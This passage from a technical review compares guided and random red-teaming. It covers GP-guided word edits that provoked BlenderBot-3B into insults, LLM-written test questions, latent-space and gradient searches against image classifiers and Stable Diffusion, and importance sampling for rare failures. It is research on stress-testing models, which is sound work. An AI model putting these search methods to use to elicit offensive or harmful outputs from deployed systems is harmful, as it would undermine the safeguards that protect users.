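Both studies also tried making new inputs to find failures outside the pool. Lee and colleagues replaced up to three words in a message, using a language model to suggest substitutes that fit the sentence and were the same part of speech. One GP picked a message that looked promising to edit, and another predicted which edit would score highest. BlenderBot-3B gave a harmless answer to "What do you think of our group? What are your first impressions?" After edits that included changing "first impressions" to "own reactions", it replied that the group were "a bunch of nerds".

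That example is mild, but the failure rate on ConvAI2 rose from 4.3% to 44.0%, far above the 6% that any search of the original pool could reach. With Stable Diffusion it rose from 27.6% to 71.3%. The comparison doesn't include random edits, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the GPs and how much from editing. When the search also used the offensiveness rating but could send only inoffensive messages, the failure rate on ConvAI2 fell from 45.0% to 21.2%.

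Two rival methods used a language model to write new messages. One prompted the model with high-scoring examples, and the other trained it on messages that had caused failures. Both first had to test the entire pool, which took a million extra queries for Bloom. Even so, the better of the two reached only 12.0% on Bloom, compared with 39.1% for guided edits. But on GODEL-large with Bot Adversarial Dialogue, the trained model did slightly better than guided edits, at 53.5% compared with 51.5%.

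*ProEval* has Gemini 3 Pro write new questions. The GP picks likely failures from the pool as examples, and Gemini 3 Pro is told to write a question that follows the same pattern of reasoning. A second version adds a topic chosen by a bandit rule, so that the questions don't all copy the subject of the examples. The table shows Gemini 2.5 Flash's failure rates when the GP used unadjusted embeddings.

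| Guidance for the question writer | StrategyQA style | GSM8K style |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3% | 7.3% |
| Random topic | 20.0% | 5.3% |
| Random examples | 22.3% | 6.3% |
| Examples chosen by the GP | 40.3% | 27.7% |
| Examples chosen by the GP, topic chosen by the bandit | 26.0% | 31.3% |

Comparing the GP's examples with random ones isolates what the surrogate adds. On StrategyQA-style questions, the GP's examples raised the failure rate by 18 points over random ones. Random examples did worse than none, so showing the writer some questions was not enough to help. The gain on maths was larger, at 21 points, but the comparison is less clean because only the instructions for the GP's examples told the writer to mimic the examples' reasoning.

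Unguided writing did better than the version with topics, with a failure rate of 30.3% against 26.0%. This may be partly chance. The paper reports ten runs of 100 queries, but every failure rate in this comparison ends in .0, .3 or .7, as the average of three runs would. If the queries were independent, the gap would be about twice its standard error with ten runs, but only slightly more than one standard error with three.

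The 30.3% is also unusually high for unguided writing. Gemma 3 27B, a weaker model, failed only 20.5% of Gemini 3 Pro's unguided questions. When five other language models wrote unguided questions for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the failure rates ranged from 6.5% to 15.1%. Repetition is one possible explanation, because Gemini 3 Pro's unguided questions were the least varied of any method's. If a model often fails on one type of question and the question writer keeps writing that type, the failure rate will be high even though the test has found only one weakness.

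Guidance helped more consistently against the other four targets. OpenAI's GPT-5 failed on 18.9% of StrategyQA-style questions from the version with topics and adjusted embeddings, compared with 5.1% of unguided ones. On maths questions, the rates were 16.8% and 3.2%. Across these four targets and both types of question, every guided version Huang and colleagues tested found between 2.4 and 6.4 times as many failures as unguided writing.

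### Were the failures real?

Lee and colleagues checked their judge on BlenderBot-3B with the ConvAI2 pool. They took 500 random queries from each of three methods and had three crowd workers vote on whether each exchange was offensive.

| Method | Judge flagged | People flagged | Both flagged | Share of the judge's flags that people confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided edits | 224 | 186 | 131 | 58.5% |
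| Language model shown examples | 55 | 48 | 21 | 38.2% |
| Language model trained on failures | 89 | 48 | 25 | 28.1% |

The workers saw no failure in more than 40% of the exchanges from guided edits that the judge had flagged. But they still found nearly four times as many failures among the method's queries as among either rival's. They also flagged 55 of the 276 exchanges that the judge had passed. The workers didn't check results from random testing or the plain GP, so their ratings can't be used to correct the main comparison.

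It is easier to judge whether an answer is wrong than whether it is offensive, provided the answer key is right. When *ProEval* chose questions from existing benchmarks, it used the benchmarks' own answers. For new questions, the language model that wrote them also wrote the answer key, so a mistake by that model could look like a failure by the target.

To measure this risk, four of the paper's co-authors solved 80 randomly chosen questions. Gemini 3 Pro had answered 72 correctly. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the same wrong answer on five of the other eight, so the test had counted those failures as passes. It gave a different wrong answer on two, and the right answer with faulty reasoning on one. Huang and colleagues conclude that their failure rates are underestimates.

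The published examples make that less certain. Two of the five maths questions presented as failures found by guided search have numbers that can't be right, so a wrong answer to either is mainly evidence of a faulty question. In one, Peter is 40, but Quinton is 25½ according to one clue and 13⅓ according to another. In the other, a contestant answers 15 questions and gets three times as many right as wrong, which would require 11¼ right answers.

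Broken questions may also be more common in guided tests, because the writer is told to copy problems that are already hard. The 80 questions came from both guided and unguided methods, so they don't show whether the error rates differed. Checking only the flagged failures, separately for each method, would be more informative. Until then, the results for questions chosen from existing benchmarks are the more trustworthy evidence.

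### Were they different failures?

Lee and colleagues measure variety with *Self-BLEU*, the average overlap in wording between each text in a set and all the others. It is based on BLEU, a score designed for machine translation. Their version of BLEU takes the geometric mean of two shares, the share of a text's words that appear in the other texts and the share of its two-word sequences that do, and lowers the score of texts that are too short. Self-BLEU runs from 0 to 100, and a lower score means more variety.

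For example, "how do I pick a lock" and "how do I pick a lawyer", the two questions compared earlier, share five of their six words and four of their five word pairs. The BLEU score of either against the other is 100 × √(5/6 × 4/5), or about 82. The first question would score very low against "ways to open a door without its key", which asks much the same thing. Self-BLEU therefore detects repeated wording, but a set of paraphrases can score as varied even when they all expose the same weakness.

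Search methods find different numbers of failures, and failures in larger sets tend to share more wording. To make the scores comparable, the researchers drew 100 failures at random from each method's results, calculated Self-BLEU, and averaged it over 100 such draws.

| Search | Self-BLEU, Bloom | Self-BLEU, Bot Adversarial Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 51.6 | 42.1 |
| GP | 50.8 | 40.7 |
| GP with word edits | 48.6 | 39.8 |
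| Language model trained on failures | 58.9 | 54.9 |

The GP's small lead over random testing in Self-BLEU is by design, because the researchers set its target 0.1 below random testing's score. The search could meet this target and still find more failures. The guided edits missed their target against the GPT-3.5 chatbot Friend chat, where they scored 41.4 and random testing scored 40.2.

*ProEval* uses two measures that depend less on exact wording, and higher is better for both. *Topic entropy* shows how evenly the results are spread over T topics:

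H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ / log₂ T,

where pₜ is the share belonging to topic t. Ten failures spread evenly over four topics would score close to 100%. If seven were about one topic and the other three topics had one each, the score would be 68%.

*Embedding diversity* starts from a table K of the similarities between n embeddings and calculates

D = (1/n) log det(K + εI),

where I is the identity matrix and ε is a tiny constant that keeps the logarithm finite. The determinant grows with the volume that the embeddings span, so near-duplicates bring it close to zero. Huang and colleagues rescale the result to run from 0 to 1.

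| Method | Topic entropy, StrategyQA | Embedding diversity, StrategyQA | Topic entropy, GSM8K | Embedding diversity, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection from the pool | 68.4% | 1.00 | 67.1% | 1.00 |
| GP selection from the pool | 71.9% | 0.71 | 75.8% | 0.70 |
| Unguided writing | 99.3% | 0.57 | 99.6% | 0.78 |
| Writing from the GP's examples | 95.2% | 0.95 | 96.2% | 0.99 |
| Writing from the GP's examples, with topics | 99.0% | 1.00 | 98.8% | 0.95 |

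When the GP chose from the pool, its results covered the topics slightly more evenly than those of random selection, but results within a topic were more alike. This similarity is to be expected, since the GP follows up on past failures. When a language model wrote the questions, giving it the GP's examples made the questions more varied, possibly because Gemini 3 Pro repeats itself without examples. Choosing topics as well made little further difference.

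The embedding diversity figures may not describe failures alone. They are calculated from 100 samples, but random selection on GSM8K would find only about 70 failures even in ten runs of 100 queries, so the sample probably included questions that the model answered correctly. The failures could therefore be similar to each other even if the whole sample is varied.

### How common were the failures?

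Random testing produced failure rates from 0.6% for the filtered Bloom pool to 35.5% for Marv, so a random tester needs between 3 and 170 queries, on average, to find a first failure. The experiments therefore show that guided search can find failures faster, but not that it can find failures that random testing would miss.

The Bloom pool provides some evidence that near misses can guide the search. At a failure rate of 0.8%, the 50 random starting messages have only a 33% chance of including a failure, so the GP would usually have started with only scores below the threshold, yet it still reached 10.3%.

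BlenderBot-3B and GODEL-large are small, older chatbots that are fairly easy to provoke. *ProEval* tested much more capable models, but it searched for wrong answers rather than harmful ones. Neither study searched for rare, dangerous behaviour in a model with strong safety training.

### Decoding new text from a latent space

There is much less evidence for the full method, which decodes new prompts from latent codes. *SPARTA* (Zinkovich, Antonov and colleagues, 2025) uses a method close to this one to search for rewordings that make a model fail. The models it tests take an image and a question, such as "What might the young girl be using to eat her dessert?", and mark the part of the image that answers it.

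The search uses SONAR, an existing text autoencoder with a billion parameters, to encode the original question, then draws nearby codes from a normal distribution. It decodes each code into a new question and gives it to the target model, which marks an area in response. The score is the overlap between the marked area and the correct one, divided by the total area the two cover. Reinforcement learning then moves the distribution towards codes that lower this score, with a penalty for straying too far from the original question.

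Zinkovich and colleagues report success rates up to twice those of earlier attacks on two datasets, with exceptions for two models. This is good evidence that a decoder can turn latent codes into usable test inputs for a model that reads text. It doesn't show that Bayesian optimisation would work on such models, because their search doesn't use a surrogate. The factor of two also compares their method with earlier attacks rather than with decoding random codes near the original, which would be the equivalent of random red-teaming.

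A reworded question only counts if it still means the same thing, and the researchers found this hard to check automatically. They labelled 310 pairs of questions by hand and used the labels to test several automatic checkers. By those labels, only 67% of the rewordings that the best checker accepted kept the original meaning. Some apparent failures may therefore have been reasonable answers to a different question.

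Other researchers have built parts of the full method for different purposes. *BOReFT* (2026) trains a small addition to a frozen language model that lets it decode short codes into text, with a penalty like a VAE's to keep the space of codes orderly. It then searches that space for words and molecules. *LatentPrompt* (2025) uses a language model to decode new prompts from an embedding space, but does so to improve a model's performance, and mentions Bayesian optimisation only as a possible addition. Maus and colleagues have applied Bayesian optimisation to adversarial prompts for text and image models.

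## Does it find more failures in image models?

The full method suits image classifiers better than chatbots, because a decoder can turn almost any latent code into some kind of picture. Software-testing researchers have searched latent codes since at least 2020, mostly with genetic algorithms and other heuristics instead of a Gaussian process. Their searches can find wrong answers after generating far fewer images than random sampling, but many of those images are unrecognisable or carry the wrong label. In one direct comparison, random sampling produced more real failures in less time. Bayesian optimisation has done well in a related task, but there it searched named attributes, not latent codes.

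### Searching the codes of a VAE

Kang, Feldt and Yoo (2020), in *SINVAD*, trained one VAE on MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and another on SVHN, which holds colour photographs of house numbers. The target models were small neural networks that read the digits. Starting from a test image i₀, a genetic algorithm adds random noise to its code to make a population of codes, decodes them and gives each resulting image i the score

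f(i) = ∞ if the classifier gives i the same label as i₀, and ‖E(i) − E(i₀)‖ otherwise,

where E is the encoder. Codes with low scores survive and recombine. This score gives no partial credit, so the search has no guidance until some image changes the classifier's answer. From then on it looks for the image most like the original that still gets a different label.

Such images lie close to the boundary between two labels. To confirm this, Kang and colleagues switched off random parts of the classifier and measured how much its predictions varied. The variation was 0.75 for the generated MNIST images and 0.14 for ordinary test images. But an image near the boundary can be ambiguous to people too, and one published example could be read as a 4 or a 9.

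A second experiment is better evidence that the search finds real weaknesses. The researchers swapped the labels on a growing share of the 0s and 1s in a classifier's training data. The search began turning one digit into the other more often well before the error rate on the ordinary test set rose. They compared SINVAD with a search over raw pixels, which produced images that looked like static, but they did not compare it with random codes from the same VAE.

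Byun, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2020), in *Manifold-based Test Generation for Image Classifiers*, did make that comparison. They used a *conditional* VAE, whose decoder takes a label as well as a code, so each image comes with its intended answer. A second VAE, trained on the codes of the first, made random codes decode to more realistic images. The random method drew 32-number codes from a standard bell curve. The guided method used *particle swarm optimisation*, in which a group of candidate codes moves through the space and their movements depend partly on what the rest of the group has found. For a code u, it tried to maximise

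C(u) = w₁(e^σ − 1)/(e^σ + 1) + w₂ Σ e^(−uᵢ²).

Here σ is the classifier's uncertainty about the decoded image, measured by switching off parts of the network at random, and w₁ and w₂ are weights. The second term favours codes near the centre of the latent space, where the decoder is more reliable.

The tests targeted two classifiers, one with 99.15% accuracy on MNIST and one with 92.71% accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. Each method ran until the classifier had disagreed with the intended label on 1,000 images. People then removed the images that were unrealistic or didn't match the intended label.

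| | MNIST, guided | MNIST, random | Fashion-MNIST, guided | Fashion-MNIST, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,324 | 300,256 | 3,617 | 12,128 |
| Failures that people accepted, out of 1,000 | 310 | 663 | 542 | 687 |
| Images per accepted failure | 11 | 453 | 7 | 18 |
| Running time | 17 min 50 s | 5 min 42 s | 23 min 13 s | 6 min 57 s |
| Accepted failures per minute | 17 | 116 | 23 | 99 |

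The guided search was about 42 times as efficient as random sampling on MNIST and 2.6 times as efficient on Fashion-MNIST, measured by the number of images. The gain was larger where failures were rarer. But random sampling was about seven times as fast on MNIST and four times as fast on Fashion-MNIST, and Byun and colleagues concluded that it was the better method.

The two measures give different results because each guided MNIST image took about 280 times as long to produce as a random one. Measuring the classifier's uncertainty means running it many times, and the count of generated images probably leaves out most of those runs. If every run counted as a query, much of the guided search's advantage could disappear. Measuring uncertainty this way also involves switching off parts of the network, which requires access to its internals that a tester of a commercial model wouldn't have.

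Random sampling still finds accepted failures faster than the guided search when human checking time is included, but the gap is smaller. Checking an MNIST image took 1.7 seconds, so checking 1,000 took about 28 minutes, longer than either method needed to run. In total, each accepted failure took about 3 seconds with random sampling and 9 with the guided search. Searching for images the classifier is uncertain about seems to lead to images that confuse people too, even though the score includes a term meant to prevent this. Another score might do better, so the result is stronger evidence against this particular search than against guided search in general.

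### An unguided method that beat two guided ones

The method of generating random inputs can matter as much as guiding the search. *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (Duan, Dwyer and Yang, 2026) describes LATTE, which takes a correctly classified image, picks a random image from another class, moves the first image's latent code up to halfway towards the second's, and decodes the result. LATTE does not use earlier results to choose the next test, so it counts as random red-teaming as this report uses the term.

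It was compared with SINVAD and with Mimicry, a method from *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (2024). Mimicry searches the latent space of a *generative adversarial network* (GAN), an image generator trained to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. All three methods started from the same 100 images and had the same budget.

| Target model | SINVAD | Mimicry | LATTE |
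|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-4 (MNIST) | 322 | 2,451 | 2,982 |
| VGG16 (CIFAR-10, small colour photographs) | 684 | 4,287 | 5,513 |
| VGG19 (ImageNet, photographs in 1,000 categories) | 942 | 5,614 | 6,137 |

LATTE found at least one failure for every starting image, while SINVAD found one for only 29% to 44%. The paper gives the budget as 10,000 images per starting image in one place and 10,000 in total in another, so the failure counts can be compared with each other but don't give reliable failure rates. Failures were also not rare on the largest dataset, where VGG19 mislabels about a quarter of ordinary test photographs.

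In a separate test on SVHN, an image counted as a failure if two classifiers disagreed on it. LATTE produced 4,991 failures in 10,000 images and SINVAD produced 738. CIT4DNN, which is designed to cover many combinations of latent values, produced 2,463. *Generating Realistic, Diverse, and Fault-Revealing Inputs with Latent Space Interpolation* (2025) criticises CIT4DNN for looking for rare inputs instead of a model's weaknesses, but CIT4DNN still found over three times as many disagreements as SINVAD.

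These results don't isolate the effect of guidance, because each method used its own image generator. Duan and colleagues also count any changed prediction as a failure, but an image halfway between a 4 and a 9 may look like a 9, in which case the classifier was right to change its answer. They measured how far the images had moved from the originals, using embeddings from the image model DINOv2, and LATTE's had moved least. On MNIST, its average distance was 0.112, compared with 0.135 for SINVAD and 0.159 for Mimicry. However, a short pen stroke can change which digit an image shows without changing much else, so a small distance doesn't guarantee that the original label is still correct.

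### How many of the failures are real?

A wrong answer on a generated image counts against the classifier only if the image is *valid* and still shows what its label says. An image is valid if a person can confidently recognise it as something the classifier is supposed to handle. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, asked 220 people to check images from five tools for both properties. Two people looked at each image, and the researchers dropped any image whose validity the two disagreed about. The table compares SINVAD with DLFuzz, which adds slight noise to an image's pixels.

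| Tool and dataset | Images judged valid | Valid images that kept their label |
|---|---|---|
| SINVAD, MNIST | 100% | 58% |
| SINVAD, SVHN | 90% | 9% |
| DLFuzz, MNIST | 100% | 99% |
| DLFuzz, SVHN | 96% | 50% |

On SVHN, SINVAD made convincing house numbers, but most no longer showed the starting digit. Only about 8% of its apparent failures passed both tests. The starting digit was always a 5, so results for other digits might differ. Pixel noise preserved the label more often, but it can only find failures very close to existing images.

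The choice of generator makes a large difference. In *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) ran the same genetic search with a VAE, a GAN and a *diffusion model*, which makes an image by removing noise from a random pattern step by step. Each image's score was the classifier's confidence in the correct label minus its highest confidence in any other label, so the search could favour images that came close to being misclassified. Each search had up to 250 rounds of 25 images.

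With the larger of two step sizes, the search changed the classifier's answer for at least 97% of the starting images, whichever generator it used. The table shows how many of these apparent failures also passed both human tests. An image counts as valid only if both of its assessors accepted it.

| Dataset | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 36 of 99 | 42 of 96 | 12 of 87 |
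| SVHN | 8 of 66 | 15 of 83 | 4 of 95 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 of 39 | 5 of 69 | 37 of 87 |
| ImageNet, teddy bears | 9 of 14 | 23 of 85 | 46 of 87 |
| ImageNet, pizzas | 15 of 25 | 44 of 99 | 63 of 73 |

The success rate can therefore be near 100% when the real one is 4%. The VAE's totals for ImageNet are small for a different reason. When Maryam and colleagues encoded and decoded 100 photographs of teddy bears, the classifier recognised only 14 of the results, so the other 86 couldn't be used as starting points. The diffusion model worked much better on detailed photographs, but its latent codes hold 16,384 numbers each. A standard GP would work poorly in so many dimensions, which may be one reason researchers have preferred genetic algorithms. The study has no random baseline, so it doesn't show how much the search contributed.

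Testers often use automatic filters to avoid paying people to check every image. Riccio and Tonella tested two, DAIV and SelfOracle, which train a VAE to reconstruct the classifier's training images and reject any new image that it reconstructs badly. The filters agreed with people 78% of the time overall, but they did badly on the errors that matter most for a latent-space search. They accepted every one of SINVAD's SVHN images, including those that people rejected, and they could not detect that a label had changed. DAIV also rejected 59 of 99 slightly noisy MNIST digits that people could read easily. The filters measure how closely an image resembles the training data, so they have little basis for rejecting an image that a similar VAE has just decoded.

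Another approach is to make the search itself avoid implausible images. *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (2021) adds a VAE's estimate of how probable an image is to the quantity the search maximises, much as Byun and colleagues added a term for central codes. With a GAN, testers can use *truncation*, which moves each code w towards the average code w̄:

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄), with ψ between 0 and 1.

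At ψ = 0.6, a code keeps 60% of its distance from the average. In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026) tried several values of ψ and asked two people whether each of 25 failure-causing images was a valid example of its intended class. On MNIST, the number they accepted rose from 11 without truncation to 20 at ψ = 0.6, then fell to 17 at ψ = 0.5. On CIFAR-10, it rose from 13 to 17, which could easily be chance with so few images.

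Truncation at ψ = 0.6 made the MNIST images less varied, reducing the average perceptual distance between them from 0.194 to 0.152. Pulling every code towards the average may also steer the search away from the unusual inputs where rare failures lie. An adaptive version lowers ψ only as far as each image needs. On MNIST it produced 15 valid failures from 161 starting codes, compared with 11 from 504 without truncation, and its images were also more varied.

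### Bayesian optimisation over named attributes

The clearest gain for Bayesian optimisation comes from a search over image attributes rather than latent codes. *Efficient Exploration of Image Classifier Failures with Bayesian Optimization and Text-to-Image Models* (Le Coz, Ouertatani and colleagues, 2024) tested a classifier that decides whether a photograph contains a dog, with over 99% accuracy on ordinary validation images. Each test was described by five attributes: the weather, the location, the time of day, the dog's colour and the viewpoint. Removing impossible combinations, such as snow inside a house, left 1,032. For each one, the image generator Stable Diffusion made pictures from a prompt that listed the attributes, such as a brown dog seen from the side in a city on a sunny day.

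Each combination's score was the classifier's accuracy on 50 matching pictures. For reference, the researchers measured all 1,032 combinations in advance, which took about 200 hours on one graphics processor (GPU). Accuracy was 98% for a white dog seen from the side on a sunny beach, but 66% for a blue dog seen from behind in foggy mountains at night. The goal was to find the 103 combinations with the lowest accuracy. These made up a tenth of the total, so the targets were common by design.

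The best surrogate early in the search was a linear model called *Lasso*, which predicts the accuracy of a combination as

a = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … .

Each x is 1 if the combination has a particular attribute value, such as "night", and 0 otherwise. Lasso chooses the weights to fit the accuracies measured so far, with a penalty on their total size that sets unhelpful weights to zero. After ten random tests, the search repeatedly picked the combination with the greatest predicted drop below the lowest accuracy found so far. Lasso gives no uncertainty estimates, so this rule seems to amount to picking the lowest predicted accuracy.

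The search found all 103 of the worst combinations after about 300 tests according to a figure caption, or about 410 tests (40% of all combinations) according to the main text. Testing in random order would take about 1,023 tests on average to find all of them. At 12 minutes per test, the search would need 60 to 80 GPU-hours instead of about 200. This comparison slightly overstates the search's advantage, because random testing takes so long to find the last few. After 300 to 410 tests, random testing would have found 30 to 41 of the 103, so the search found about 2.5 to 3.4 times as many with the same number of tests.

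A genetic algorithm also did much better than random selection, though not as well as the surrogate. *Combinatorial testing*, which picks a small set of tests that contains every pair or triple of attribute values, was barely better than random.

Lasso could succeed with so little data because it had only about two dozen weights to learn, and the attributes seem to have affected accuracy roughly independently. If fog and darkness each lower accuracy, a few tests of each are enough to predict that accuracy will be low on foggy nights. But the same model can't represent a failure that occurs only when two attributes that are harmless separately appear together. Le Coz and colleagues acknowledge that their search could miss a combination that is difficult for a different reason from the others.

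The image generator may also have caused some of the apparent failures. Nearly all its pictures of a green dog in the mountains on a rainy night were cartoons, while replacing rain with snow produced realistic ones. To remove bad pictures, the researchers used CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a text, and kept a picture only if it matched its own prompt better than any of the other 1,031. They sometimes had to generate hundreds of pictures to get 50 that passed. But every prompt mentioned a dog, so this filter checked the setting and the dog's appearance more than whether the picture showed a recognisable dog.

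An accuracy near 90% measured on 50 pictures also has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so chance partly determined which combinations ranked among the worst 103. All the search methods used the same stored results, so the comparison between them is fair, but new pictures would produce a somewhat different list.

### Searching image generators with gradients

Text-to-image models can fail by drawing the wrong thing. *Discovering Failure Modes of Text-Guided Diffusion Models via Adversarial Search* (Liu, Kortylewski and colleagues, 2023) presents SAGE, a method for finding such failures. SAGE starts from a prompt such as "A photo of a cat" and tries to make the requested object disappear or come out distorted. It checks the images with a group of classifiers that estimate whether the object is present.

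SAGE searches in three places. The first is the latent code, which for these models is the random noise from which an image starts. The second is the embedding of a single token added to the prompt. The third is the wording of the prompt. Here a language model suggests possible next words, and SAGE picks the one closest to an embedding that it has optimised to cause failure, repeating this for up to ten words. All three searches use *gradients*, which show how a small change in each number of the input would change the judge's score.

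The table gives the share of searches on Stable Diffusion 2.1 that succeeded, after three people had checked the images.

| What the search changes | SAGE | Baseline | Baseline method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting noise | 80.7% | 12.5% | A standard gradient attack |
| Embedding of one extra token | 87.5% | 0% | Random sampling |
| Readable prompt | 59.8% | 6.4% | Step-by-step search with the same language model |

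Only the token search has a random baseline. That baseline scored zero partly because success required more than 80% of the resulting images to fail, which a random embedding is very unlikely to achieve. These embeddings usually don't correspond to any real word, so an ordinary user couldn't type them. The readable prompts are more relevant to everyday use, and a search for those counted as a success if more than 10% of the images failed.

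Some readable prompts exposed surprising weaknesses. "A photo of a cat and fish" usually works, but replacing "and" with "fighting" left the cat out of 97% of the images. "A photo of a cat tracking bears" left out the cat 96% of the time. Other prompts failed on numbers, viewpoints or parts of objects. DeepFloyd, a generator with a stronger language model for processing prompts, handled several of these problems better, but 52.1% of SAGE's prompt searches on it still succeeded.

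In the latent space, SAGE found starting noise that produced distorted images or only a background without the requested object. This noise mostly looked like an ordinary random draw, and statistical tests flagged 12.7% of the successful samples as unusual, compared with 75.0% for the standard gradient attack. Random sampling could also find some of these failures. In five object categories SAGE had identified as fragile, random noise gave an unrelated image 2.7% of the time with Stable Diffusion 2.1, 9.2% with version 1.5 and 50.5% with the older model GLIDE. Once a tester knows which categories to try, a few dozen random images will usually be enough, so SAGE mainly contributed there by identifying the categories.

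The judge needed a lot of work before the results were trustworthy. At first, most of the images scored as failures did contain the object, and the search had found images that the classifiers got wrong. Liu and colleagues then added a classifier trained only on the outlines of objects. In a test of 40 searches, this raised the share of real failures from 32.5% to 77.5%.

SAGE also needs far more access than Bayesian optimisation does. To calculate gradients, a tester has to run the generator on their own hardware and trace each score back through its internal calculations. Even then, the gradients fade over the hundreds of steps that turn noise into an image, and SAGE works only because it adds a shortcut from the starting noise to a later step. Outsiders testing a generator offered only through a website or programming interface get no gradients and may not be able to choose the starting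 noise, so they would have to rely on a black-box search over prompts, like the one Lee and colleagues ran on Stable Diffusion.

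## Does guided search still work when failures are very rare?

In most of the language and image tests so far, random testing found a failure within a few hundred queries. Researchers have also tried guided search on events with rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Its results ranged from finding a first failure with thousands of times fewer tests than random testing needed to finding nothing. Most of this research tries to measure how often a failure occurs, which can't be learned just by finding one.

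### Learning from weaker agents

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, tested agents trained to control a simulated car and a simulated humanoid. Each test used a random track shape for the car or random starting joint positions for the humanoid. The car failed if it hit a wall, and the humanoid failed if it fell over. The median humanoid agent fell about once in 110,000 tests.

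Each test recorded only a pass or a fail, so near misses gave no guidance. An agent this reliable would fall only about three times in 300,000 tests, too few for a predictor to learn from. The researchers instead trained a neural network on results from earlier in the agent's training, when it fell far more often. The network predicts f(x), the probability of failure from starting condition x. To choose each test, the search draws a batch of random starting conditions and runs the one with the highest f(x). This resembles pool-based search, but with a neural network in place of the Gaussian process (GP).

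| Median number of tests to a first failure | Car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Replaying starts that caused failures in training | – | 10,000 |
| Choosing starts with the predictor | 5 | 33 |

The median saving was 198-fold for the car and 3,100-fold for the humanoid. The saving in time was smaller, because training the humanoid's predictor took 70 minutes. Including that training, finding a fall took 76 minutes, compared with 77 hours for random testing.

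These counts leave out the tests run while the agent was learning, almost 300,000 for the humanoid. A developer has to run those anyway to train the agent. But an outside tester who had to run them all would use more tests than random testing needs to find a first fall.

The method also relies on the assumption that weaker agents fail in ways related to the final agent's failures. Replaying old failures relies on a stronger version of this assumption, and it found no failures for one of the five humanoid agents because that agent had learned to handle all the replayed starts. A tester of language models could train a predictor on an earlier or less carefully trained version of the target, but the predictor might miss failures that only the final version has.

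### From finding failures to measuring their rate

*Importance sampling* turns a search into a measurement. The tester draws inputs from a distribution q that favours likely failures, then gives each failure a weight that corrects for this. If D(x) is the probability of input x in normal use, the failure rate is

p = average of [D(x) / q(x)] × C(M(x)), with x drawn from q,

where C(M(x)) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The estimate is right on average for any q that gives every possible failure some chance of being drawn.

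Suppose a pool of a million equally likely prompts contains 10 that cause failures, a rate of 1 in 100,000. A search picks out 1,000 suspicious prompts, including 8 of those 10. The tester then makes 2,000 queries, drawing half from the suspicious prompts and half from the whole pool.

About 8 of these 2,000 queries will produce failures, so the raw failure rate is 0.4%, which is 400 times the true rate of 10 in a million. But the tester was about 500 times as likely to draw each suspicious prompt as in random testing, so each of these failures gets a weight of about 1/500. The estimate is then 8/500 divided by 2,000, or 8 in a million, which is close to the true rate. Random testing would need about 800,000 queries to find as many failures.

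The shortfall comes from the 2 failures outside the suspicious group. The tester will draw one of them in only about 1 run in 500. When that happens, the failure gets a weight of 2 and raises the estimate to about 1 in 1,000. The estimate is right on average over many runs, but nearly every run misses these failures. If the suspicious group had contained only 1 of the 10 failures, the typical estimate would be ten times too low, and a tester who did a single run would have little chance of noticing.

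Uesato and colleagues also used importance sampling to measure their agents' failure rates. They drew random starts and kept each with probability √f(x), where f(x) is the predicted probability of failure from start x. A start with a predicted failure probability of 4% was therefore 20 times as likely to be kept as one with 0.01%. Using f(x) without the square root would have made it 400 times as likely. They prove that the square root gives the smallest error if f is accurate and the outcome from a given start is random.

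They then counted how many tests each method needed to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three 95% of the time. Guided search needed 750 tests for the car, compared with 11,000 for random testing, and 15,000 for the humanoid, compared with 510,000. These reductions, of about 14-fold and 34-fold, are much smaller than those for finding a first failure, because a good estimate needs samples from all the common kinds of failure, while a search can find one failure by returning to the most dangerous starting condition.

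Uesato and colleagues argue that their results show good coverage. This is reasonable, but counting any estimate within a factor of three of the true rate as a success is a loose test. If the predictor had missed half the failures, the typical estimate would be half the true rate and would still pass.

### Small language models with known answers

Wu and Hilton studied the same problem in language models. They used tiny models with one, two or four layers, and the rare event was the model outputting a particular token (a word or piece of text) next. The inputs were random strings from eight known distributions, such as English words or hexadecimal characters. Each token in a string was drawn independently, which makes D(x) easy to calculate. The target tokens had probabilities between one in a billion and 1 in 100,000, and each method could run the model about 65,000 times, so random sampling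 would usually miss the target.

Two of their methods search for inputs that trigger the target. One considers each position in the input separately and favours tokens that raise the model's score for the target. The other takes a random walk through possible inputs, changing one token at a time, so that it samples from

q(x) ∝ D(x) × exp(s(x) / T),

where s(x) is the model's score for the target token and T controls how strongly the search favours high scores. Both methods use gradients, so they need access to the model's internals. They also benefit from a graded score, since s(x) can rise long before the target becomes the model's first choice.

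The alternative, *activation extrapolation*, runs the model on random inputs instead of searching for a triggering one. It records the *activations*, the internal numbers from which the model calculates its output. The better of two versions splits each set of activations into two parts, then combines every first part with every second part. This turns about 65,000 real samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the method counts how many would produce the target. The estimate is accurate if the two parts vary independently. The other version fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

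Wu and Hilton scored each estimate p̂ with the formula

loss = p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1.

An estimate ten times too high has a loss of 1.4, and one ten times too low has a loss of 6.7. The table shows the average loss over the eight distributions.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess (equivalent to random sampling) | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Bell curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
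| Recombined activations | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Position-by-position search | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Random-walk search | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Both search methods beat both extrapolation methods, and all four beat random sampling, though the bell curve only barely. The random walk did best on the two larger models, probably because their outputs depend more on combinations of tokens. On the four-layer model, its loss was still 1.48, which is what an estimate almost four times too low would score.

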